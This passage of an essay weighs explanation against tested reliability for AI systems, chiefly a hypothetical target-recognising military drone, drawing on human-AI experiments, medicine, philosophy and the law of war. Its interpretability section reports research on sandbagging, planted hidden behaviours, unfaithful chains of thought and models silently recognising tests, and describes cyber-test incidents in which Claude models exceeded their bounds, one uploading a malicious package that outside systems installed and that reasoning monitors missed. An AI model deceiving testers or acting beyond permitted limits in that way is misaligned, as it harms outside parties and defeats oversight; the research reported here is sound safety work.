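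Nanda's essay still recommends interpretability as one of several imperfect defences, partly because its mistakes may differ from those of behavioural tests. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, December 2025) describes how the DeepMind team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The team now picks practical tasks on which it can measure whether a technique helps, and simple techniques sometimes beat elaborate ones.

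### Audits with planted faults

One way to measure this is to plant a fault in a model and see whether auditors can find it. Researchers then know the right answer, which they almost never do with an ordinary model.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game of this kind about sandbagging, which means deliberately performing worse than one can. One team of auditors examined ten models without knowing which were sandbagging. Sparse autoencoders and probes for sandbagging showed promise, but the researchers tried them only after the game. Because they already knew the answers by then, the results are weak evidence that the tools would have worked during the game.

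A larger benchmark, *AuditBench* (2026), contains 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country. The models' answers to direct questions do not reveal these behaviours. An AI agent investigated the models with various sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that used other models to generate many different questions for the model under investigation. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, so a high score against one kind of fault may not apply to another.

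In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another model's activations in ordinary English, and a second to rebuild the activations from the description. If the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, the description must have kept much of the information. AI Beat (2026) reports that the descriptions kept 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations of Anthropic's Claude models. According to Noqta (2026), auditors using this method in a test with a hidden motivation found the motivation 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with under 3 percent for other methods. They therefore still missed it at least 85 percent of the time.

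An army could run the same kind of trial. Its engineers could train ten networks, five that rely on snow and five that don't, and ask an outside team to sort them without flying any drones. A team that guessed would have a 1 in 252 chance of sorting all ten correctly. As with test flights, to show a miss rate below 1 percent, the team would have to identify 299 faulty networks without a miss. The result would apply only to cues like those the engineers had planted, and real training may produce subtler ones.

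### Reasons that a model writes down

Some systems write out reasons for what they do. Many language models produce a chain of thought, which is working written before the answer. Language-model agents do this repeatedly between actions, and some robots use vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text. Suppose a new version of the drone uses a vision-language model to write "turret and tracks visible, enemy tank" before it attacks. An officer can read that much more easily than a list of features.

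But the sentence is another output of the same model, and training may have made it sound right without making it match what determined the attack. Written reasons are more informative when the model needs them to do the task. Nanda suggests that on problems near the limit of its ability, a model probably has to store intermediate results in its chain of thought. Recognising a tank in a clear photograph is easier, so the model could classify the object as a tank before writing anything, and the reasons would then play no part in the decision.

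In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' written reasoning leaves out something that influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent.

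Testers could do the same with the drone by treating snow as the hint. If the drone attacks a tank on snow, ignores the same tank on mud, and never mentions the ground in its reasons, the reasons are unfaithful. This test works only for cues that testers already suspect.

More recent measurements compare a model's text with descriptions of its activations. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6, natural language autoencoders produced descriptions suggesting that the model had recognised a test without saying so in its text. Noqta puts the rate at about 16 percent on tasks involving destructive code and 26 percent on a coding benchmark, but under 1 percent in real conversations. A model that recognises tests may behave better in them than in service, and its written reasons might not warn testers of this. But the descriptions can also be wrong, so the rates are only suggestive.

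### Diagnosis after the fact

The most detailed recent investigation of models' stated reasons followed a series of real failures in cybersecurity tests, in which Claude models broke into outside companies' systems. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access but had connected them by mistake. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

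In July 2026 Anthropic said the models had apparently believed their targets were part of a simulation, as they had repeatedly written in their chains of thought. It withdrew that explanation in September, admitting that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on the models' own statements.

The investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately. The copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly done so in its chain of thought during the incident for about 1 percent. The investigators also edited the record and ran the model again from the same point. When they added signs that the internet was real shortly before the model committed to the upload, it acknowledged 88 percent of the time, up from about 11 percent, that the target might be real. Its rate of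 out-of-bounds actions stayed at about 45 percent, so its stated belief was a poor explanation of its behaviour. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route.

For another model, the written reasoning did affect its actions. Anthropic replayed the end of a second incident, in which an unreleased research model had attacked a real company. The model backed off within ten turns in 5.5 percent of the replays. When investigators inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the environment was real, the model backed off every time. When the inserted sentence said the environment was simulated, it never did. A chain of thought can therefore affect one system's actions and have little effect on another's, and investigators have to intervene to find out which.

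Evidence from Mythos 5's internals was weaker. In 234 actions, the model described the environment as simulated in its reasoning, but for 44 of them the autoencoder's description of its activations indicated a real environment. Anthropic considers this inconclusive because the autoencoder's descriptions sometimes contain fabricated content. It says it still trusts the written reasoning and follow-up answers most, since researchers have more experience interpreting them.

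All this came too late to prevent the incidents. Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious, partly because nobody had tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. When Anthropic later tested new monitors that read chains of thought, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they treated the model's claim that nothing around it was real as true.

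Anthropic did use the diagnosis to decide what to test next. It built a simulated version of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right in this exercise, so Anthropic is cautious about using the 30 percent figure to predict how they would behave on a real network.

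## What explanations do for operators and commanders

When a person supervises the drone, its reliability in use depends on both the drone and the person. Suppose the drone announces each attack a few seconds in advance and an operator can abort it. Together they make a mistake if the operator allows a wrong attack or aborts a right one. An explanation could reduce these mistakes by helping the operator tell right attacks from wrong ones, without changing the network.

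### How an explanation can add errors

An explanation could also simply make the operator abort less often. Suppose the drone announces 1,000 attacks, 800 of them right and 200 wrong.

| | Right attacks allowed (of 800) | Wrong attacks allowed (of 200) | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 720 | 80 | 160 |
| Explanation that makes the operator more trusting | 760 | 140 | 180 |
| Explanation that exposes the drone's errors | 760 | 40 | 80 |

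The explanation that makes the operator more trusting leads them to approve 40 more correct attacks, but also 60 more wrong ones. Researchers call accepting wrong outputs over-reliance.

With a more accurate drone, a study that counted only total mistakes could report a success even though the operator allowed more wrong attacks. If 950 of the attacks were right and the operator allowed the same percentages of right and wrong attacks as before, the trust-raising explanation would cut total mistakes from 115 to about 83 but raise the number of wrong attacks allowed from 20 to 35.

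### Experiments with explained advice

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports that in many early experiments the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised. In one, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51 percent of the time, the AI did so 87 percent of the time, and people given the AI's advice with explanations did so 75 percent of the time. People would have improved by agreeing with the AI more often, whether or not they understood the explanations.

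Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, workers alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI alone 84 percent. Workers who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89 percent. Those who also saw an explanation, in which LIME highlighted the words that most influenced the AI's answer, reached 88 percent, which was not a significant difference.

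On the beer reviews and the admission test, explanations made workers more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes there and learned to be wary.

The AI's confidence scores were hard to improve on because they already showed workers where to be careful. The AI got 8 of the 50 beer reviews wrong, and 7 of those were among the 25 it was least confident about. The drone's score may be a much worse guide. If its network has learned to look for dark shapes on snow, it could give a dark lorry on snow a very high score.

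*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Explanations made no significant difference.

Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the two together beat either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person usually made the result worse. In one experiment, an AI identified birds correctly 73 percent of the time, people 81 percent and the two together 90 percent. With fake hotel reviews, the AI was also right 73 percent of the time, but people were right only 55 percent of the time and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also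 worse at judging when to trust the AI.

If the drone recognises tanks better than an operator watching a grainy video feed, the operator may therefore lower its accuracy. An army could still want the operator there, because aborting an attack on a real tank and allowing one on a bus count equally in an accuracy score, and most commanders would accept several aborted attacks to prevent one on a bus. The experiments also varied widely, so the average may hide that some explanations help and others do harm.

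### When a readable model hides its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people catch more of a model's errors when they can see its formula. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model. One version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula.

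People who saw this short formula were better at predicting its output. They did not follow its ordinary predictions any more closely, although most would have been more accurate if they had. The researchers then showed everyone a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the formula greatly overpriced. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not.

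The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. When they added a warning that its combination of rooms was unusual, estimates improved and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. The disadvantage was also absent in the experiment where people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. For the drone's operator, an alert such as "unfamiliar ground" might therefore be more useful than a diagram of the network, provided the detector behind it works.

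The formula did help the researchers themselves. They could read how much each bathroom added to the price, so they knew that an apartment with too many bathrooms would expose an error.

### When checking is easy

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people accept wrong answers mainly when checking them takes too much effort. Across five studies, 731 people had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze, using advice from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Some also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze. If the answer was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

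The highlighted route made no clear difference on small and medium mazes. On the largest mazes, where solving was hard but following a line was easy, it reduced over-reliance. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", were no better than no explanation. People also checked more carefully when the reward for a correct answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents.

In the most obvious version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. Counting each person as one trial, the upper bound on the rate of accepting wrong answers is still about 18 percent. The colour change was also more an alarm than an explanation. It was possible because a program can detect when a line crosses a wall, but no program can reliably detect when the drone has mistaken a bus for a tank.

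People can also check a highlighted route by seeing whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas a heat map doesn't let them confirm that a vehicle is a tank. The drone could offer something easier to check, such as an enlarged picture with a box around the supposed gun barrel. An operator could then see in a second or two that the barrel was a tractor's exhaust pipe, though a plywood tank would still fool them.

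### Trust is the wrong thing to measure

The best-known attempt to build explanations for users was the explainable AI programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which ran from 2017 to 2021. In DARPA's own review of the programme, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) say its goal was to enable end users to "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Gunning and Aha had earlier called for systems that users can "appropriately" trust, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. The word "appropriately" matters because the explanation that added errors in the table did so by increasing trust.

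Explanations can easily increase trust. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), people working on loan applications rated their trust at 2.98 out of 5 without an explanation and 4.22 with an interactive one. Explanations swayed novices most. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found that people who trusted an AI more were also more likely to abandon their own correct judgement when the AI disagreed. Their better understanding of the system, real or perceived, partly accounted for this over-reliance.

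A better measure compares people's decisions before and after they see the AI's advice. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of software that detects cyberattacks on drones, uses this method. It measures separately whether people switch to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and whether they keep their first answer when it was right.

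An army could run the same test on its drone crews with recorded flights. Showing crews about 42 wrong attacks with an explanation and 42 without would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 40 to 70 percent, assuming independent responses. The army would need to test its own crews because most of the experiments on explanations used online workers who judged reviews, apartments or mazes, with no lives at stake. Trained crews might notice a poor explanation sooner, or they might have no time to read it.

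### Wood's case for training over explanation

Wood argues that explanations have little value during combat, and starts with weapons that nobody supervises in flight. If a drone's operator is not watching, nobody can read its explanations until the mission is over. Explanations written beforehand would have to cover every angle, temperature and kind of light in which the drone might encounter a vehicle. A complete list would be too long to use, and a short one would leave out something important.

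For supervised weapons, Wood thinks a short explanation may omit whatever misled the network, while a full one takes too long to read and may require training in computer science. An explanation can also look useful when it isn't. In an example Wood takes from Cynthia Rudin, two heat maps for the same photograph of a dog were nearly identical, though one showed the evidence that the animal was a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it was a flute.

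Wood also worries about how armies would react to explainable weapons. Commanders might assume that anyone trained on a similar system could supervise an explainable weapon, or treat explainability as a checklist item to complete before deployment. Either could lead them to spend less on training crews with the particular system they will use. Wood wants those crews to be more like handlers than users, ideally training alongside the system from its development onwards.

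The model for this is the handler of a combat assault dog. Wood also describes a pet, Buddy, who sniffs in at least six distinguishable ways, including one for suspecting that food is nearby and another for knowing it is and trying to find it. Wood knows from the sniffing when to put Buddy on the leash. A stranger with a written description would struggle to do the same, because "faster and more frantic" means little to someone who has never seen Buddy sniff normally. An animal psychologist who understands dogs better than Wood does might still be worse at predicting what Buddy will do.

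Wood's military example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. Wood blames failures of teamwork between people and machines, and doubts that an explainable system would have prevented them. The ship's own data support part of this view. They showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending, so the crew needed a clearer display and better communication more than an explanation of how the software worked.

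### How far the dog analogy goes

Armies rely on dogs without access to their minds, but a handler has explanations of the dog's behaviour as well as a record of its successes. Wood describes Buddy as sniffing *because* there is food or *because* another dog has passed, and acts on these explanations. They are rough and learned by experience, but Wood can use them to predict what Buddy will do next. The drone gives its crew no comparable signs unless engineers build them in.

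Handlers also get constant feedback. If Buddy sniffs in a certain way and then finds a sandwich, Wood learns that this kind of sniffing can mean food. A drone crew may never find out whether the vehicle they hit was a tank, so years of service could make them more confident without making them better at predicting errors. Training on a range would give them feedback, but only about the conditions on that range.

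A dog's character is also fairly stable, whereas engineers can replace the drone's network overnight. A crew that had learned how the old network behaved might then be worse off than a new crew, because it would expect the wrong errors. A fault in the network also affects every drone that uses it, whereas a bad habit affects only one dog. Wood accepts that dogs and machines differ in many ways but thinks they are alike in the ways that matter here. That view seems right for a stable system whose crew sees its mistakes, but doubtful for one that changes every week.

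The case for explaining the drone is also stronger for a commander than for an operator with five seconds to decide. A commander planning tomorrow's mission has time, and the most useful explanation could be a single sentence saying that the network relies on snow. The commander would then know to keep the drone away from mud, without needing a list of every situation it might meet. Wood could fairly reply that testers should discover this and pass it on as a limit on use, so the commander would not need the explanation. The reason still helps when the limit is vague. A commander told only to use the drone in winter would not know from that limit what to do about a thaw in January.

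### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot software had classified each jet as an incoming missile. The Tornado was returning to base, and the equipment that should have identified it as friendly was not working.

The crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide. British investigators found that the software's criteria for recognising a missile were too broad, that the crew's training had not focused on spotting false alarms, and that the battery lacked its normal communications with headquarters.

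An explanation alone might have made the crew more certain that the alarm was right. "Fast, descending and heading towards the battery" would have accurately explained why the software raised the alarm, and the description was true of the Tornado. To doubt the alarm, the crew had to know that a friendly jet returning to base can look the same. With that knowledge, the explanation could have prompted them to check. More time would also have helped, but mainly if they could have used it to reach someone who knew where the friendly aircraft were.

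The Patriot case therefore supports Wood's view that training is important. It also suggests that training should cover the ways the system goes wrong, which someone must identify before instructors can teach them.

### AI-supported targeting in 2026

Armies also use AI to propose targets for people to approve. Marijan (2025) writes in *Through a Glass, Darkly* that reports of such systems in Gaza caused alarm, and that Israel has disclosed little about how they work. Israel says it does not use AI to select targets without human involvement. Marijan asks how much a commander has to understand to be accountable for using such a system.

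In September 2026, witnesses warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The experiments on over-reliance give that warning some support. An officer who approves 300 proposed targets in a ten-hour shift has two minutes for each, and the approvals offer little protection if the officer would also have approved most of the wrong ones. The debate has also covered a deadly strike on a school in Iran earlier that year, though the strike does not by itself show that AI chose the target or that an explanation would have stopped it.

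Human judgement can fail without any AI. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. Ramos gave permission to shoot, the platoon fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos opposes letting machines make such decisions in close combat, but thinks AI that flagged contradictions between the reports and sensor feeds might have changed the outcome.

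More reasons to fire would not have helped Ramos, who already had plenty, but evidence against firing might have. Bansal and colleagues tried something similar by highlighting the best evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure. Workers then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

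## Whether measured reliability is enough without an explanation

Armies rely on soldiers and dogs without being able to inspect their reasoning, and some philosophers think people can rely on AI in the same way. Their argument has two premises:

1. Reliability is a rate of success in stated conditions.
2. Testers can measure such a rate without knowing how the system works.

If both premises are true, nobody needs an explanation to establish that a system is reliable. The first is close to the White House's definition. The second seems to hold on a test range, where testers counted the tank drone's 300 flawless runs without looking at its network. But an army needs to know the drone's success rate in a war.

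### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used examples from medicine to defend the view that measured reliability can be enough without an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

London also thinks that doctors have harmed patients by trusting explanations more than trials. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because a theory implied that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Theories of disease also guide much of drug development, but about nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved.

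If an opaque system diagnoses patients more accurately than an interpretable one, choosing the interpretable one can lead to avoidable deaths. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) replies that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes. That preference isn't evidence of how accurate either kind of system is, but a system can't help patients if clinicians refuse to use it.

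London doesn't think one good test score is enough. In London's view, regulators should approve a system only for tasks on which testers have validated it with data from varied settings. Testers should also look for conditions in which its accuracy drops, compare it with ordinary care and repeat the checks as practice changes. By this standard, the drone's 300 runs would support using it only over snow.

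### Grounds for trusting a process

The philosopher Juan Durán defends a related view, computational reliabilism. It builds on Alvin Goldman's idea that a reliable process can justify a belief even if the believer can't say how the process works. In Goldman's example, a reliable espresso machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a good cup from a bad machine is luck.

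*Grounds for trust* (2019), by Durán and Nico Formanek, applies this to computer simulations, which have too many steps for anyone to check. It gives four grounds for trusting a simulation: verification and validation, agreement between different models, a history of successes and failures with similar methods, and expert knowledge. Expert knowledge is the weakest because it can be idiosyncratic. Each ground must itself be reliable, and the paper leaves open where this chain of justification ends.

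In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the view to machine learning and adds social evidence, such as whether other scientists accept the results after debating and retesting them. Reliability here means a tendency to produce true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, which is more than a good record so far.

Durán accordingly denies that accuracy is sufficient. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 ID photographs to distinguish criminals from other people by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they retrained it with random labels, it did no better than guessing. They took this as evidence that the original result was not due to overfitting. Durán still thinks the network's output did not justify believing that anyone was a criminal, because what counts as a crime depends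 on law and society, and the network had no connection with established knowledge about either.

The drone could pass the same check with random labels, because its network would fail to learn from labels that match no pattern in the pictures. But "dark shape on snow" is a real pattern, so passing would not rule out that the network relies on it.

Computational reliabilism is therefore more demanding than the two-premise argument. It requires grounds beyond the test score, though nobody has to know how the drone's network works. Some of those grounds are weak for the drone, because it has no combat history and there is no scientific theory of what a tank looks like in pixels.

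Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, add an objection to relying on explanations. A program that explains an opaque algorithm may be opaque too, so its users need a reason to trust the explanation, and using a second program to explain the first would raise the same question. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) suggests judging explanation methods by their own demonstrated reliability. Engineers can test heat maps this way by changing the input pictures, without understanding every step the program takes to draw the maps.

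### When a measured rate carries over

According to *Grounds for trust*, a process that is reliable in one situation is very likely to be reliable in a similar one, "all things being equal". Much depends on what counts as similar. A person would consider a tank on mud similar to a tank on snow, but the network may not treat them as similar.

Suppose engineers think it equally likely that the network has learned to recognise the shape of a tank or to look for dark shapes on snow. Both rules would produce flawless runs over snow, so the odds stay even after 300 such runs, or 300,000. If the first rule would succeed on 99 percent of runs over mud and the second on 10 percent, the engineers' best estimate of the network's success rate over mud is the average, 54.5 percent.

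An explanation can improve that estimate. Suppose a heat map would highlight only the tank 90 percent of the time if the network used the tank's shape, and 30 percent of the time if it used snow. A map that highlights only the tank then makes the shape rule three times as likely as the snow rule. The estimate for mud rises to 0.75 × 0.99 + 0.25 × 0.10, or about 77 percent.

Ten successful flights over mud would be far better evidence, because the first rule would produce ten successes about 90 percent of the time, and the second about once in 10 billion attempts. Knowing the mechanism is therefore most useful for conditions that testers can't reproduce or wouldn't otherwise have thought to test.

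Some ways of extending a measured success rate to new conditions don't require explaining how the network works. Testers can't sample runs at random from a future war, which would give a sound estimate however the drone worked, but they can vary the test conditions. A drone that succeeds over snow, mud, sand and grass will probably succeed over gravel, unless gravel differs from all four in some way that affects the network. The army can also use the drone only in tested conditions, or extend its use gradually while recording failures. Someone still has to decide which differences in conditions are important enough to record.

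Durán cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, as an example of a system that may be only locally reliable. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local clinicians' best diagnosis. The comparison is imperfect because the local clinicians could have been wrong, and journalists reported that IBM had exaggerated many claims about the system.

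A network that predicted deaths from pneumonia shows more clearly how a measured rate can fail to hold once a system is in use. It ranked patients with asthma as low risk, which was statistically correct. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, so fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the ranking to decide whom to send home would take away the treatment that had kept their death rate low.

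London thinks the network correctly predicted who dies under standard care, and that hospitals should use it only for that prediction. That seems correct, but people had to know why patients with asthma survived before they could see that the network's predictions answered a different question from the one a hospital might ask. They needed an explanation of hospital practice as much as one of the network.

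### How far the comparison with medicine holds

Retraining can change what a network responds to, so in this respect a retrained drone is more like a new drug than a new batch of aspirin, which is the same molecule in every trial and every tablet.

Doctors also have reason to expect a drug to work outside its trial even if they don't know its mechanism, because patients share much of their biology with the trial participants. London admits that patients often differ from trial participants and that doctors then rely on judgements they can't fully explain. There is less reason to expect the drone to work outside its test conditions, because two networks can be equally good at finding tanks on snow while relying on different features.

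An enemy can capture a drone and experiment on it, and once the enemy finds a weakness, last month's success rate may be out of date. Medicine has only a partial equivalent of this problem. Headaches don't become resistant to aspirin, and although bacteria do evolve resistance to antibiotics, they can't capture a drug and experiment on it.

Medicine also uses knowledge of mechanisms when it is available. Early in the Covid pandemic, researchers using an AI system called BenevolentAI proposed baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment. Durán reports that other scientists objected that the drug could block signals the body uses to fight viruses, and so might harm patients with weak immune systems. Because the mechanism was known, doctors could identify which patients might be at risk.

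Most medical AI advises a doctor, who can ignore it, whereas the drone acts by itself. In a review of the medical debate, Blackman finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

London could accept all these differences and reply that the drone needs more testing, in more varied conditions, after every update. That is a fair answer if the army has time for the tests. Otherwise, the army has to find other evidence or accept a weaker claim about the drone's reliability.

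### Why a good explanation is not enough either

The opposite argument is that a good explanation makes measurement unnecessary. It also has two premises:

1. A faithful explanation shows how the system decides.
2. Anyone who knows how a system decides can tell that it will work.

If the explanation is partial, the first premise is false. An explanation that covers 999 of every 1,000 decisions the drone makes can be faithful and still omit the mechanism that causes it to mistake buses for tanks.

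If the explanation is complete but the mechanism is bad, the second premise is false. "It attacks any large dark shape on snow" could be a perfect description of the drone. Someone who knew this could predict many of its failures, and would conclude that it was unreliable. Similarly, Durán points out that Wu and Zhang could identify the parts of their network responsible for its high score, but this did not justify its verdicts about people.

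Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, explain why better explanations don't close this gap. Researchers check an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model, and the model's reliability by comparing its outputs with the world. A more faithful explanation therefore only describes the model better. Oh and Jin are mainly concerned with scientists who treat a model's workings as a discovery about nature, and they think such a claim requires outside evidence even if the model is perfectly reliable. For prediction alone, they agree with the reliabilists that a good record can justify belief.

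Post hoc explanations may also be only approximate. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve users' understanding and help clinicians justify what they do, but neither benefit establishes how often the system fails.

In some fields, engineers judge reliability mainly by understanding what causes success or failure. Structural engineers can't load a thousand copies of a bridge until they collapse, so they calculate how it will bear weight from well-tested theories and measured properties of steel and concrete. London accepts that explanations can support claims of reliability in such fields because engineers know the important causes and can measure them. Engineers can calculate the drone's braking distance this way, but not how reliably it recognises tanks, because nobody has a comparable theory of how pictures of tanks differ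 from pictures of everything else.

### The dispute in the law of war

Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, find nothing in the law of war that explicitly prohibits opaque AI or demands perfect accuracy. But they conclude that using a fully opaque weapon could violate the law, because many legal duties require foresight.

They think interpretability is most useful during development, when engineers have time to find weaknesses and reviewers can limit the weapon's use accordingly. In the field, a commander needs only a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will behave in that situation. They cite a suggestion that it would probably be enough to know how inputs affect behaviour. Tests could provide much of this knowledge, for example as a table of the drone's failure rates by terrain, light and type of camouflage. They also warn that a weapon is harder to predict if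 it keeps learning after deployment or chooses some actions at random to confuse the enemy. A table of failure rates would soon be out of date for a drone that kept learning.

Their later chapter, *Performance or Explainability?* (2023), offers a guideline for cases where improving performance reduces explainability, or the reverse. The law requires a minimum of both, and once a weapon meets both minimums, performance takes priority. The Asser Institute (2024), a research centre for international law, says that a weapon that performs worse makes more errors, while one that is harder to explain makes it more difficult to hold its users accountable.

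Suppose an army can choose among three drones. The first follows written rules and succeeds on 90 percent of runs. The second uses a neural network that engineers can partly explain and succeeds on 96 percent. The third uses a neural network that nobody can explain and succeeds on 98 percent. If the law required a success rate of at least 95 percent and at least a partial explanation, the army should choose the second drone. If the law didn't require an explanation, it should choose the third.

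There is no agreed scale for explainability, and the minimum acceptable performance depends on where a military uses the weapon. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, give the example of Iraq's inaccurate Scud missiles. Many countries condemned Iraq for firing them at Israeli cities, but a legal review might have approved the same missile only for use in places without civilians. Similarly, a weapon that is bad at distinguishing civilian from military objects might be lawful if it operates only underwater. The minimum for explainability should presumably vary too, though it is harder to say by how much.

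The trade-off is also less fixed than the guideline suggests. If engineers learn from an explanation that the drone relies on snow, they can retrain it, which could improve its performance over mud.

In the Lieber Institute article, William Boothby asks whether test results can replace an explanation. A system might get the right answers in tests for the wrong reasons, then apply the same logic in combat with disastrous results. Boothby doesn't give a general answer, because how much confidence people need depends on the system's proven performance and on what would happen if it went wrong. A decision to use a nuclear weapon might require complete confidence. Boothby also expects a state fighting for its survival to pursue a weapon that gives it a significant advantage, even if some readings of the law would prohibit it.

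Wrong reasons cause failures only where they lead to different decisions from the right ones. Testers can therefore address Boothby's worry by choosing cases where the two would differ, such as a tank on mud or a dark lorry on snow. Good results on those cases can replace an explanation where snow is concerned, but testers must first suspect that the system is relying on snow.

### People are opaque too

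Kovite (2019), in *I, Black Box*, doubts that a human decision-maker could supply an explanation, though demands for one often assume so. Kovite cites experiments in which people confidently gave false reasons for their choices. In one, people who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent. When asked why, none mentioned the word pair, and some said their mother used Tide. In another, people chose the more attractive of two women from photographs, and the experimenter sometimes secretly swapped the pictures. People noticed only a quarter of the swaps, and when they missed one, they readily explained a choice they had not made.

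Researchers now test language models in much the same way, by giving a model a hint and checking whether its written reasons mention the hint. People and models can both leave out what influenced them, so it would be unfair to reject a machine merely because its stated reasons may be false.

Boothby thinks that human errors are easier to identify and learn from than machine errors. Kovite's example of the American strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 partly supports this. Before the strike, which killed about 40 civilians, a member of the aircraft's crew asked whether the people outside might be civilians and was told that they were hostile because the Taliban controlled the compound. That reply assumed the crew had the right building, which was the point in doubt. Investigators can see from the reply where the reasoning failed, even without knowing what the speaker was thinking.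 A drone's records could be similarly useful if they include the pictures and scores. Investigators can also run the drone's network again with changes, which they can't do with a person.

Kovite goes further and suggests that explainable AI might be easier to correct than people, and that a well-designed algorithm would be unlikely to show confirmation bias. The second claim depends on building such an algorithm. The comparison with people also doesn't show that the drone is reliable. Armies have long experience of how soldiers behave and what mistakes they make, and a new soldier resembles earlier ones much more closely than a new network has to resemble the last.

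### Explaining for the sake of accountability

Durán and Jongsma accept that a doctor is not justified in acting on results just because they are trustworthy, since questions of responsibility and the patient's wishes remain. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear.

Measuring a weapon's reliability leaves open who should answer for its mistakes. Suppose tests in every relevant condition show that a drone makes a wrongful attack on one run in 10,000, and it later burns a bus in such an attack. Explaining the strike might hardly change the estimate of the drone's failure rate, which already allows for rare mistakes. But investigators would still want to know whether the enemy had tampered with the drone, the commander had ignored a limit on its use, or the manufacturer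 had hidden a fault.

Kwik and Van Engers point out that criminal responsibility usually depends on what a person knew or intended. For some crimes, the International Criminal Court requires that the accused knew the result "will occur in the ordinary course of events". If nobody understands a weapon, its users and designers can say that they couldn't have foreseen what it did, which could protect them from criminal responsibility.

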